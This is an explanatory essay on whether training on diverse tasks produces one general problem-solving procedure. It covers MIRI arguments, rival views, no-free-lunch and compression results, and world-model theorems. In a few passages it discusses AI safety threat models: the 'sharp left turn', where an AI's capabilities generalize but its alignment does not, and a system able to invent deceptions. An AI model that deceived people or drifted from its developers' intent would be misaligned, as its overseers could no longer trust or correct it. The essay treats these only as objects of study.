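# Shared structure of the world as a reason general problem-solving might emerge from diverse training

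## What is the argument, and who makes it?

According to the argument from shared structure, an artificial intelligence system that learns enough different tasks will end up with one reusable way of solving problems, because one such method is simpler than a separate trick for every task. The same method can work across tasks because logic, cause and effect, and physics are the same in chemistry as in carpentry. It would also work in fields that the training did not cover.

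The argument appears mostly in AI safety research. Its best-known proponents work at or are associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and they use it to forecast what future systems will be able to do. Their opponents expect training to produce many narrower skills, and they expect broad competence to be only the sum of those skills.

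### Training, heuristics and general procedures

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, often billions, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, encoded as numbers, and combines these with the weights in successive layers of arithmetic to produce an output. Training sets the weights. Developers choose a measure of how good an output is and run the network on a batch of examples. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Developers repeat this a huge number of times.

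Nobody picks the rules that a trained network follows, and a good score does not reveal them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in very well because a designer searched for a way to do that beforehand, and the cap itself does no searching. A network can do well in the same way, using good responses that training has given it, or it can work out a good response each time.

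A network generalizes when it does well on inputs that were not in its training data. A network trained to recognize cats in photographs generalizes a little if it recognizes a cat in a new photograph, and more if it also recognizes cats in charcoal sketches. Researchers call inputs of a kind that the training did not contain out-of-distribution. The argument from shared structure concerns extreme cases, in which whole fields of activity were missing from the training.

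Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, compare two drivers in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice has moved to a new town and memorizes separate turn-by-turn directions to the hardware store, the grocery store, and her office. Beth studies a map instead. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, while Beth has to stop and plan, but Beth can drive to an address she has never visited or find a way around rush-hour traffic.

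Each of Alice's routes is a **heuristic**, a rule that gives good answers on a limited class of inputs without computing them in a way that works generally. Together, her routes form a **bundle of heuristics**, many such rules in one system, each active on its own inputs and sharing nothing substantial with the others. Beth has a **general procedure**. She models the streets and searches the model for a path, and she uses this same process everywhere with only small adjustments.

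A third driver knows a few dozen stretches of road (the bridge, the ring road, the one-way loop around the market) and combines them differently for each trip. This driver has a **library of shared parts**, meaning components that serve many tasks in different combinations, with no single master process. The driver can reach many unfamiliar addresses, as long as known stretches lead there. Anyone who watched the driver run errands for a few months could mistake them for Beth.

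The line between old and new tasks depends partly on how we count tasks. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2020 that the game-playing program AlphaZero trained only against itself and then faced human opponents, who play in other styles. One can call that a single task, or two tasks with successful generalization from one to the other.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument has four premises and an optional fifth.

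1. Domains share structure: some regularities hold in many of them, so that learning them in one helps in others.
2. A compact procedure can exploit this structure, doing the work of a great many special rules.
3. Training on diverse tasks produces that procedure rather than a bundle of heuristics.
4. The procedure then works in domains that the training left out.
5. (Optional.) The procedure arrives suddenly.

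Each premise can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Surgery and car repair obey the same physics, but perhaps nearly everything a surgeon needs to know is about bodies, in which case the two domains share too little to help. A compact procedure might exist in principle but take impossibly long to run. Training might never find it, either because a bundle already scores well on every training task, or because gradient descent moves by small improvements and no series of them leads there. (Hubinger and colleagues call this second obstacle the problem of reachability.) The procedure might also carry over to a new domain but lack the facts it needs there. Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, grants that a system could have all the mental machinery that physics requires and still be bad at physics, as many clever people are. All of this could happen gradually.

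A weaker version of the argument replaces "procedure" in premises 2 and 3 with "library of shared parts". Premise 4 then becomes the narrower claim that the system can handle new domains only to the extent that its parts happen to apply to them.

### The case for a common core

The compression idea was in print by 2019. Hubinger and colleagues asked when a trained network would itself search through possible plans for one that scores well. Part of their answer was that learning algorithms favor simple solutions, and that instructions for finding a good action can be much shorter than a list of good actions for every situation. They did not think this applied everywhere. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and they thought many networks of that time were more likely to learn a set of highly tuned heuristics.

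Yudkowsky stated the claim more bluntly in 2022. He wrote that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that it fits any environment with plenty of regularity. This covers premises 1 and 2, and Yudkowsky regards this structure as the reason general intelligence exists, instead of just a collection of unrelated special-purpose solutions. For premise 3 he gave a mechanism, which he described as "reality hits back". A false belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, and a faulty way of forming beliefs leads it to make them across many tasks. Each wrong prediction lowers its score, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to repair the fault, with the corrections from every task pushing in the same direction.

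Soares, also writing in 2022, described good capabilities as an "attractor well", a state that training tends to reach from many starting points. He argued that many different training scenarios teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies these lessons, he suggested, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie separate facts about combining and dividing bags of apples.

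*General intelligence*, an article on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, compares a smith's work with a ship captain's. An ancient Greek who had never heard of the brain's cortex or cerebellum would see almost nothing in common between the two trades. Someone who knows a little neuroscience may notice that both require steering one's muscles in real time while correcting errors, and building long plans out of practiced chunks. The article describes this example as hugely oversimplified. It shows how two domains could share mental work without sharing any visible subject matter, but leaves open how much of the work they share.

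In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares set out some mathematics behind the claim that reality corrects predictors. Suppose a system has good grounds for giving a blue sky an 80% chance and a gray one 20%. If its reward is the probability it gave to what actually happened, reporting those figures honestly yields an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Reporting that blue is certain yields 0.8, so the system learns to exaggerate. Developers therefore use the logarithm of the probability as the score. The honest forecast then averages about −0.50 (in natural logarithms), while false certainty brings an infinite penalty whenever the sky turns out gray, so honest probabilities score best. Because there is one sound scoring rule and one world to predict, two good predictors that start from the same information will come to agree.

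That much seems right, but only the predictions converge here, and premise 3 is about the method that produces them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress, on the same page, that the stock market, the chess program Stockfish and a human brain have very little in common inside. Alice and Beth both get to the hardware store, and only a new address would show which of them has the map. So the need to match reality does not by itself favor a general procedure over a sufficiently large bundle. Simplicity has to supply the rest of the argument, which requires that the general procedure be shorter and that gradient descent favor short solutions. Those claims have to be tested by calculation and experiment, because the proponents have no theory that would settle them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no mature formal theory of generality exists yet, and that they would very much like one.

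They also disagree with an ally over premise 5. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing, by analogy with Turing-completeness and probability theory. A system for manipulating symbols either can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, or it cannot, and even very simple systems can. In probability theory, a few requirements for consistent reasoning permit only one set of rules. General intelligence might likewise be an ability that a system either has or lacks, and that mathematics permits only one way of having. Ruthenis describes it as a "heuristics generator", a component that works out good rules for an unfamiliar environment without long trial and error. He thinks this component is necessary because any mind is smaller than the world around it and has to rely on summaries. A mind cannot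 know in advance what the next useful summary will look like, so it must be able to model anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares write instead that generality "admits of degrees". IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a variant of the algorithm that mastered Go also broke records at chess and excelled at Atari video games. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay raised another weakness in the analogy with Turing-completeness, which is that a system needs extremely little to be Turing-complete. If general intelligence is similar, the neural networks of 1995 may already have had it, and there is no great threshold still to cross.

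### Abilities that nobody trained for

Premise 4 is why these writers care about the argument. If it holds, the list of tasks a system was trained on is a poor guide to what it can do.

Soares expects that an AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training in the tasks it performs best. Soares compares this to humans, who reached the Moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. Soares predicts a **sharp left turn**, in which a system's abilities begin to work far outside the domains it was trained on, but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers intended, does not. The term does not refer to an AI rewriting its own code. Soares allows that self-improvement is one route to a sharp left turn, but notes that humans surpassed the other animals without being able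 to redesign their brains.

Ngo reached a milder form of the same expectation in 2020 by asking where training data could come from. In what Ngo calls the task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each job separately. Ngo expected this to work well where data are plentiful, as with self-driving cars, but not for a job like running a company. There are few chief executives to learn from, the job depends on the state of an entire industry and society, and nobody can simulate all that for the billions of practice steps that such training often takes. An AI would therefore have to become good at the job by generalizing from other tasks. Ngo's evidence was GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text, which achieved record scores on other language tasks without being trained specifically for them. Ngo's argument assumes less than Yudkowsky's because it relies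 on a range of reusable skills, which a library of shared parts could provide as well as a single core could.

For safety, this implies that leaving a subject out of an AI's training would not make the AI harmless. The LessWrong article compares an AI that knows how to do only good things to one that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving is the same task in both cases, so an AI that learns one also learns the other unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it. The article just as firmly rejects the opposite extreme, that playing tic-tac-toe requires a mind able to do anything a human can. Even superhuman Go did not require such a mind. The important question is where a particular pair of skills, such as engineering and reading human motives, falls between these extremes.

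Ruthenis thinks nearly all abilities are almost as closely related as driving a red car and driving a blue one. On this view, a system that can invent a new field of mathematics already has the machinery to invent a deception. Bensinger is a little more cautious, and suspects that one could in principle build a narrow system that performs open-heart surgery in a messy, ordinary operating room, but expects people to build a general reasoner first. The physical world is too big to think about in full, so a mind that acts in it needs rules for deciding what to think about, and because the problems vary so much, those rules must be very general.

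### The rival view

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stated the opposing view most fully. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes general intelligence as a property of a whole industry of AI systems. These systems provide services such as translation or design, including the service of developing new services. Together they can in time do every task people want done, at a superhuman level, though no single system needs to be a general problem-solver. Drexler holds that broad capabilities are best built by combining more focused ones.

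Drexler's services model conflicts with the argument from shared structure less directly than it seems to. He calls the model partly descriptive and partly prescriptive, and it is about what engineers will and should do. Premise 3 is about what forms inside one network if engineers do train it on everything. Hubinger and colleagues could accept both, and they suggest that restricting each system to a narrow task might avoid general search.

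Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the idea of generality. They argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival and feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess by human standards but poor compared with programs that are not hard to write. Given finite resources, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should outperform one that tries to cover them all. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that brains are general in the same sense as computers, because they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with the time and memory people really have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all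 possible problems.

The reply is true, but it doesn't refute premise 1, which is about the domains that this world contains. Those domains might all lie within the sliver. Astrophysics does, although evolution never selected for it. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the single procedure, but they recommend that AI acquire generic knowledge and use models of the world to plan and to take on new tasks without further training. That advice makes little sense unless tasks have a good deal in common.

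*Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a practitioner's version of the rival view. It says that language models are more general than earlier technology, but that improving their knowledge is more piecemeal than most people appreciate. A blunter objection is that intelligence is just many skills. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* that the skills overlap substantially, which is the point in dispute.

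Ruthenis is the firmest believer in an all-or-nothing core, yet gives one of the clearest descriptions of a library of shared parts. A language model that is given the line "vulpnftj = -1" and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that variable name. In 2023, Ruthenis explained this with a tree of modules. A low-level module slots in a variable's name, one above it solves an arithmetic equation, and a still higher one handles mathematical reasoning in general. Each prompt puts the modules into a suitable arrangement. Ruthenis concluded that the models had a vast store of ready-made abilities but could not make new modules. *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, went further and compared the competence of language models to isolated points in the space of problems, each with a small neighborhood around it. Both judgments concern the models of their time, which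 much stronger ones have since replaced.

The commenter who questioned the Turing analogy drew the opposite lesson from the same systems. The commenter argued that people had for decades supposed that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required a core of generality, and that each ability had turned out to be made of separate parts, like any other technology. Ruthenis replied that without true generality, humans would find the world far less comprehensible and would see octopuses succeed by methods nobody could follow.

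## What do different domains have in common?

A theorem seems to rule out the first premise, that domains share structure. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all methods of learning from examples do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems, and people often cite them as proof that each problem needs a method designed for it.

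A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of the first six. The labels of inputs 7 and 8 then have four possible combinations. The table shows how two predictors score on each combination.

| True labels of inputs 7 and 8 | Predictor that answers 0, 0 | Predictor that answers 0, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
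| 0, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other pair of answers also averages 50%, however the predictor arrived at it. A predictor that continues a perfect pattern from the first six labels does no better than one that breaks it.

The averages come out equal because the calculation gives every row the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the six known labels carry no information about the other two. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Under Wolpert's assumption, the next symbol is as likely to be 0 as 1, though most people would expect another 1. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved a second version of the theorem that doesn't use equal weights. It shows that for every learner there is some problem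 on which it will probably do badly although another learner would do perfectly. That doesn't matter if the problem never comes up. Neither theorem settles premise 1, because the answer depends on which problems the world contains.

### How simple are real data?

Goldblum and colleagues approach this question using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs the data. One line of code can output a million 1s, but a program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to include the whole list. Most sequences are like the coin tosses, and at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

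From this they derive a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose a classifier predicts the labels of a dataset well. Then anyone who wants to send the labels to a person who already has the inputs can do it cheaply, by sending the classifier's program and a short list of corrections. Random labels almost never allow such savings, because there are far fewer short programs than there are possible lists of labels. So on random labels, a classifier can beat guessing by only about as many bits as its own program takes up. For n examples and C possible labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss of at least

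ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where K(p) is the length of the classifier's program in bits, c is a small constant, and ln C is the loss from pure guessing. With two labels, a hundred million examples and a program of a million bits, the largest possible improvement on guessing is about 1%.

Real datasets compress far more than random data would. Goldblum and colleagues ran an ordinary file compressor, bzip2, on a set of Amazon reviews and on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. The compressed files, including the decompression program, took up 393.2 megabytes and 8.36 gigabytes. If the reviews had been drawn at random from all possible datasets of that size, the chance of compressing them that far would be below 1 in 10 to the power of 1,292,913,987. Shuffled copies compressed only to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes, so much of the saving, at least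 for the text, comes from the order of the data and not from a wasteful file format. The researchers also used small neural networks to compress the labels of two standard photograph collections and most of the tables they tried. The labels took up less space even after counting the network's weights and about 2.5 kilobytes of code.

Their most striking test used a network on the wrong kind of data. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which makes sense because a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears. The researchers took tables from unrelated fields, including airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into a picture in which every pixel stood for one feature. Neighboring pixels now had no particular connection. A small convolutional network still learned to classify the rows well. Most of its success followed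 from a general bound, by which the error on new cases exceeds the error on the training cases by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is roughly the compressed length of the trained network. A network that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on 100,000 examples, for instance, will with 95% confidence lose no more than about 19 percentage points on new cases.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets share a surprising amount of structure, meaning that one learner that favors simplicity can work in many fields. Their experiments support a common learner, but premise 1 requires something stronger. A table of flight delays and a table of clicks might each be simple in its own way, with no pattern in common. The researchers also trained the network from scratch on each table, so nothing it learned about flights could help with clicks.

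They also tested language models. GPT-3 was given number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which yields 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 put more probability on the simple sequences. Because GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, the researchers also generated sequences with GPT-2 models whose weights were still random, to find out what the network's design contributes. In a million sequences of ten symbols, simple ones appeared exponentially more often than complex ones.

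The size of this effect matters, and a test on longer sequences gives a better idea of it. For sequences of 100 symbols, the researchers measured complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces the sequence when repeated. Purely random sequences averaged 98.36. Untrained GPT-2 models of three sizes averaged between 97.99 and 98.00, which is a real difference, given 100,000 samples from each, but a tiny one. After training on text the averages were 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34. Nearly all of the preference for simple sequences in this test came from training. (Whether training leads networks to simple solutions in general is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

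### Four kinds of shared structure

Compressing data can show that they contain regularities without showing what those regularities are or whether two fields share them. Candidates for shared regularities vary considerably in how many fields they apply to.

Logic and mathematics apply most widely. If every bolt in a box is steel and this bolt came from the box, then it is steel, and the same inference works for contracts or blood samples. Counting, arithmetic and the rules of probability also work across domains. All of these would hold under any laws of physics, so they contain no information about this world in particular. A reasoner can use logic to get from assumptions to conclusions, but has to get the assumptions from somewhere else.

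Two causal regularities also seem very common, though neither is guaranteed. First, most things have few direct causes. Twenty yes-or-no variables can occur in 1,048,576 combinations, and a table of how likely each one is needs almost that many numbers. If no variable has more than three direct causes, at most 160 numbers are enough, because each variable needs only its probability given each combination of its causes. Second, mechanisms tend to change separately. When a hospital adopts a new drug, the course of the disease changes, but the way the disease produces a fever does not, so most of a doctor's knowledge remains valid.

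This second regularity has an important exception, since assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that the data contain no agents, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. For example, a firm that notices a change in demand will change how it sets prices, so a change in one mechanism causes a change in another. Much of what people would like AI to do, from management to diplomacy, involves such agents.

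*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) argues that small neural networks work well because the laws of physics produce only a tiny fraction of all conceivable data, and this fraction closely matches what such networks can represent. For example, there are 256 to the power of 1,000,000 possible grayscale images with a million pixels, and an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate entry for each image. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights do this task quite well.

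They use the example of a microphone that records air pressure at 1,000 successive moments to show how many parameters each regularity removes from the formula for a recording's probability. In general, this formula could have infinitely many parameters. But physical formulas tend to be polynomials of low degree, usually between 2 and 4, and a polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients. Locality, the principle that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, removes all terms except those that link neighboring moments, which leaves about 2,000. Symmetry, which here means that the same rule applies at every moment, reduces the number to three.

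A fourth property, hierarchy, explains why networks with many layers do better than those with one. Atoms form molecules, which form cells, which form organisms, and a network can follow such steps layer by layer. Lin and colleagues proved that multiplying n numbers in a single layer takes at least 2 to the power of n neurons. For 20 numbers that is over a million, while a deep network that multiplies them two at a time needs about four neurons per multiplication, or fewer than a hundred in all. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 thesis, continues this work and treats locality and composition from simpler parts as the two main principles behind deep learning.

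Lin and colleagues write that whether a given application has these properties must be decided case by case. Even data from a very simple physical process usually become complicated when some variables are missing or when the observer sees only a scrambled function of them. Economists and historians normally have to work with such incomplete or scrambled data.

Human text adds a fourth kind of shared structure, which complicates testing the argument on language models. People write about every subject with the same habits of exposition. A recipe and a laboratory protocol both list materials first and then give numbered commands. Textbooks in law and in physics pose a question, work through it in steps and state an answer at the end. If practice on one subject makes a language model better at another, the model may have learned something about reasoning, or it may have learned the conventions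 of worked solutions. Knowing those conventions would be useful too, but it wouldn't help in a domain that nobody has written about. Gains on tasks that don't involve human text, or on text whose form differs from that of the training material, are therefore better evidence of deep shared structure.

### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

Recent theorems connect this structure in the world to what a capable system must have learned. They build on the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which people often summarize as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The actual theorem is much weaker, since a controller that always does the same thing can count as a model.

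Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model of an environment can be recovered from the decisions of an agent that copes well with change. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not alter the environment. Someone changes the environment by forcing or shifting the values of some variables, and tells the agent what the change was. The theorem assumes that the agent decides well after every such local change and every random mixture of them. If its decisions are always the best possible, they determine the full network of causes and probabilities behind its payoff, apart from rare, finely tuned exceptions. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

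The proof works by finding the points where the agent changes its bet. Suppose the agent bets on whether a patient will develop a fever. We want to know the probability p that a certain infection causes one. We tell the agent that with probability q the patient has been infected, and that otherwise a drug has made a fever impossible. The chance of fever is then qp, and a good agent bets on fever whenever qp is above one half. If it switches its bet at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with other mixtures gives the remaining probabilities and the direction of each causal link.

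They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for *any* goal defined on the same variables. So an agent that learns to handle many changes while pursuing one goal has, in principle, learned what it needs for all the others. This result is the closest thing in the literature to a proof that broad training yields reusable knowledge, although it applies to one set of variables at a time.

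A second theorem deals with agents that act over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the state it is in and follows a fixed rule. People give it goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, to within

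√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of depth 50 and about 0.05 for goals of depth 200.

The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of opening a door. We ask the agent to try it ten times and to choose beforehand between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and of at most three, 65%. A perfect agent therefore picks "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2 and switches to "at most r" when r is 3, which suggests a probability of roughly 3 in 10. More attempts give a more precise estimate.

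Agents that only need to plan one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect even when we can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. An imperfect agent also need not have learned about rare events.

Two papers extended these results in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that cannot see the full state. As Cifuentes acknowledges, the goals in the second case still refer to the hidden state, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it no longer needs to know the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance on average rather than on every goal, which is much more realistic.

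Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that one failure rate can apply to all goals. They prove that for an imperfect agent with a fixed response to each state, however lenient the failure rate, some sufficiently long goal will exceed it. It is easy to see how this might happen. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to complete a step will, on a goal that repeats the step 500 times, have less than 1% of the best agent's chance of success. This is awkward because the 2025 bound becomes precise only for long goals. They propose judging each transition separately, using goals that depend on it alone. Where the agent does well on those, its model of that transition is accurate to within

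1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

or about 0.04 in the earlier example, where the 2025 bound gave 0.11. Elsewhere the agent's picture of the world may be completely wrong.

The objection limits the original theorem more than it refutes it. Richens and colleagues noted that their proof uses only a small set of goals. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. But "in pieces" is probably the right description of any real system, and that fits the idea of a library of shared parts.

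### Having a model and reasoning with it

None of these theorems shows that different domains require the same way of thinking, partly because each theorem concerns a single environment. Under their assumptions, a system that is competent at both chess and chemistry must encode the rules of chess and the behavior of chemicals, but the two encodings might have nothing in common.

The other difficulty lies in the word "contain". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has no settled meaning, and that researchers apply it to anything from simulators to video generators. In the theorems, an agent contains a model if someone else could work one out from its choices. Take Alice, who drives by memorized directions, and suppose that she has memorized a route between every pair of addresses in town. Anyone who asked her enough questions could draw an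 accurate map from her answers. By this standard Alice contains a map, yet she has never looked at one and does no planning. A large enough bundle of heuristics would pass the test too. Richens and colleagues say plainly that they prove the existence of a model in the agent's behavior, and not that the agent uses it to plan. (Looking inside a network for a model that it does use requires different methods.)

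*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) identifies a related gap in the earlier theorems. They treat an agent as a table that maps each labeled task or change to a way of acting, and they extract the model by trying different labels. In ordinary life, agents aren't given these labels. An agent with only its own experience must work out which situation it is in and keep what it knows in memory.

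Even a perfect world model is of little use to a system that doesn't consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports on language-model agents that could try out actions in a simulator before taking them. On tasks that required acting in an environment, the simulator was exact, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the agents' failures there. The study left out Claude and Gemini because of cost, and many of the failures came from vague instructions that the agents gave the simulator, which better models may well avoid. Still, the study separates knowing what would happen from knowing which question to ask, two abilities that people tend to lump together under the phrase "world model".

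### Common laws, different methods

The main objection to premise 1 is consistent with everything above about physics and causality. Chess pieces, proteins and negotiators all obey the same physical laws, but the regularities that matter for dealing with them are at a much higher level than those laws. Chess hardly depends on physics, since its rules are conventions and the game would be the same on a planet with different gravity. A negotiator needs to know what the other side wants and what it will do if the talks fail. Spatial locality doesn't help with chess or negotiation. In chess, for example, a bishop can threaten a piece at the opposite corner of the board.

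Protein folding is a harder case for the objection because it is a physical process. Yet Richens and Everitt mention evidence that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made accurate predictions without improving anyone's understanding of the biochemistry involved. A system can apparently be competent in a physical domain without relying on physics that a person could reuse elsewhere. Richens and Everitt suspect that such shortcuts stop working when conditions change enough. That is correct under the assumptions of their theorem, but AlphaFold was useful without meeting those assumptions.

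One answer is that the same kinds of regularity recur at every level. When physicists group neighboring atoms into blocks and treat each block as a unit, the blocks still interact mainly with their neighbors. Perhaps cells, people and firms likewise have few direct influences and consist of parts that can be studied one at a time. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), a review of the mathematics of deep networks, casts doubt on the idea that physics explains this. Whether a problem breaks into local parts depends on the question as well as the object, so questions about the same photograph can range from easy to hopeless. The review suggests instead that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. If so, some of the apparent unity of the world comes from our choice of problems. That would weaken the argument as a claim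 about nature, but perhaps not as a forecast about AI, since people will mostly train AI on problems they care about.

The reply also doesn't show that a single general procedure would emerge. Nayebi's theorems imply that the internal structure an agent needs depends on its tasks, and that tasks which fall into separate blocks favor separate modules. A world where every field has few causes and separable parts might therefore produce a system with many modules, some useful in several fields.

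A chess player and a negotiator both consider a move, imagine the response, and look for a better move if the response is bad. The same procedure could serve both, and it might be fairly short. But using it requires judging which moves are worth considering and how good the resulting position is. In chess, those judgments come from experience with pawn structures and exposed kings, and in a wage negotiation they come from knowing what the company can afford and how long the union can hold out.

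## When is one general procedure shorter than many special rules?

A procedure that serves both chess and wage negotiations still needs separate knowledge for each. Whether it is shorter than a set of special rules, as premise 2 requires, therefore depends on both the length of the procedure, which all tasks share, and the length of the knowledge each task adds. The special rules have no shared part, but they add more length per task.

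Imaginary figures for the three drivers show how the number of bits each one needs grows with the number of destinations. Suppose each of Alice's memorized routes takes 300 bits to write down. Beth's map, with instructions for planning a route on it, takes 10,000 bits, and each destination adds 50 bits for the address. The third driver's stretches of road take 3,500 bits in total, and each destination adds 100 bits for the list of stretches to drive.

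| Destinations | Bundle of heuristics (Alice) | Library of shared parts (third driver) | General procedure (Beth) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,000 bits | 4,500 bits | 10,500 bits |
| 100 | 30,000 bits | 13,500 bits | 15,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 300,000 bits | 103,500 bits | 60,000 bits |

The bundle is the shortest for up to 17 destinations, the library from 18 to 129, and the general procedure from 131. (At exactly 130, the library and the general procedure both take 16,500 bits.)

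In general, a solution with a fixed cost of F bits and a further a bits per task is shorter than a bundle that costs b bits per task when F + an < bn, or

n > F / (b − a),

provided that a is smaller than b. Beth's map overtakes Alice's routes after 10,000 / 250 = 40 destinations. When both solutions have fixed costs, the difference between those costs takes the place of F, so the map overtakes the library after 6,500 / 50 = 130.

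The order changes if the tasks share less. Suppose the destinations are more scattered, so that each one adds a small piece of map and Beth needs 90 bits per destination instead of 50. Her total then falls below the third driver's only after 650 destinations, and it never does if she needs 100 bits or more per destination. If known stretches of road rarely lead anywhere useful, the third driver might also need more, say 280 bits per destination, with Beth needing 290. Alice's routes would then take the fewest bits in total for up to 174 destinations. Adding more varied tasks to training can therefore favor or disfavor a general procedure, because it raises n but may also reduce the bits saved on each task.

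### How to count the bits

The strictest measure of length is the Kolmogorov complexity that Goldblum and colleagues applied to datasets. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where l(p) is the length of program p in bits and U is the universal computer that runs it. For the drivers, x would be the complete list of correct routes.

No program can compute K for every x. Writing a short program for x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but proving that no shorter program exists is usually impossible. Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The proponents could show that a general procedure is short by writing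 one down, but nobody could expect to prove that no bundle of special rules is shorter.

Real data also contain accidents that no rule predicts. The **minimum description length** principle deals with these by means of a two-part code. As Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets it out, we should choose the rule H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed for the rule, and L(D | H) is the number needed for the data once we have the rule. The second part is in effect a list of the rule's errors.

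Suppose someone records the height of a falling stone at 100 moments and describes the results with a polynomial, using 20 bits per coefficient. A straight line takes 40 bits but fits badly and needs 9 bits of correction per measurement, for a total of 940 bits. A parabola, which is the true law, takes 60 bits and needs 5 bits of correction per measurement, for a total of 560. A polynomial with 100 coefficients can pass through every point without corrections, but it takes 2,000 bits and merely stores the measurements in another form.

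Errors matter for the drivers as well. If each task has 1,000 cases, identifying one takes about ten bits. A general procedure that gets 25 more cases wrong per task than the special rules do would need another 250 bits of corrections, which would cancel its entire saving.

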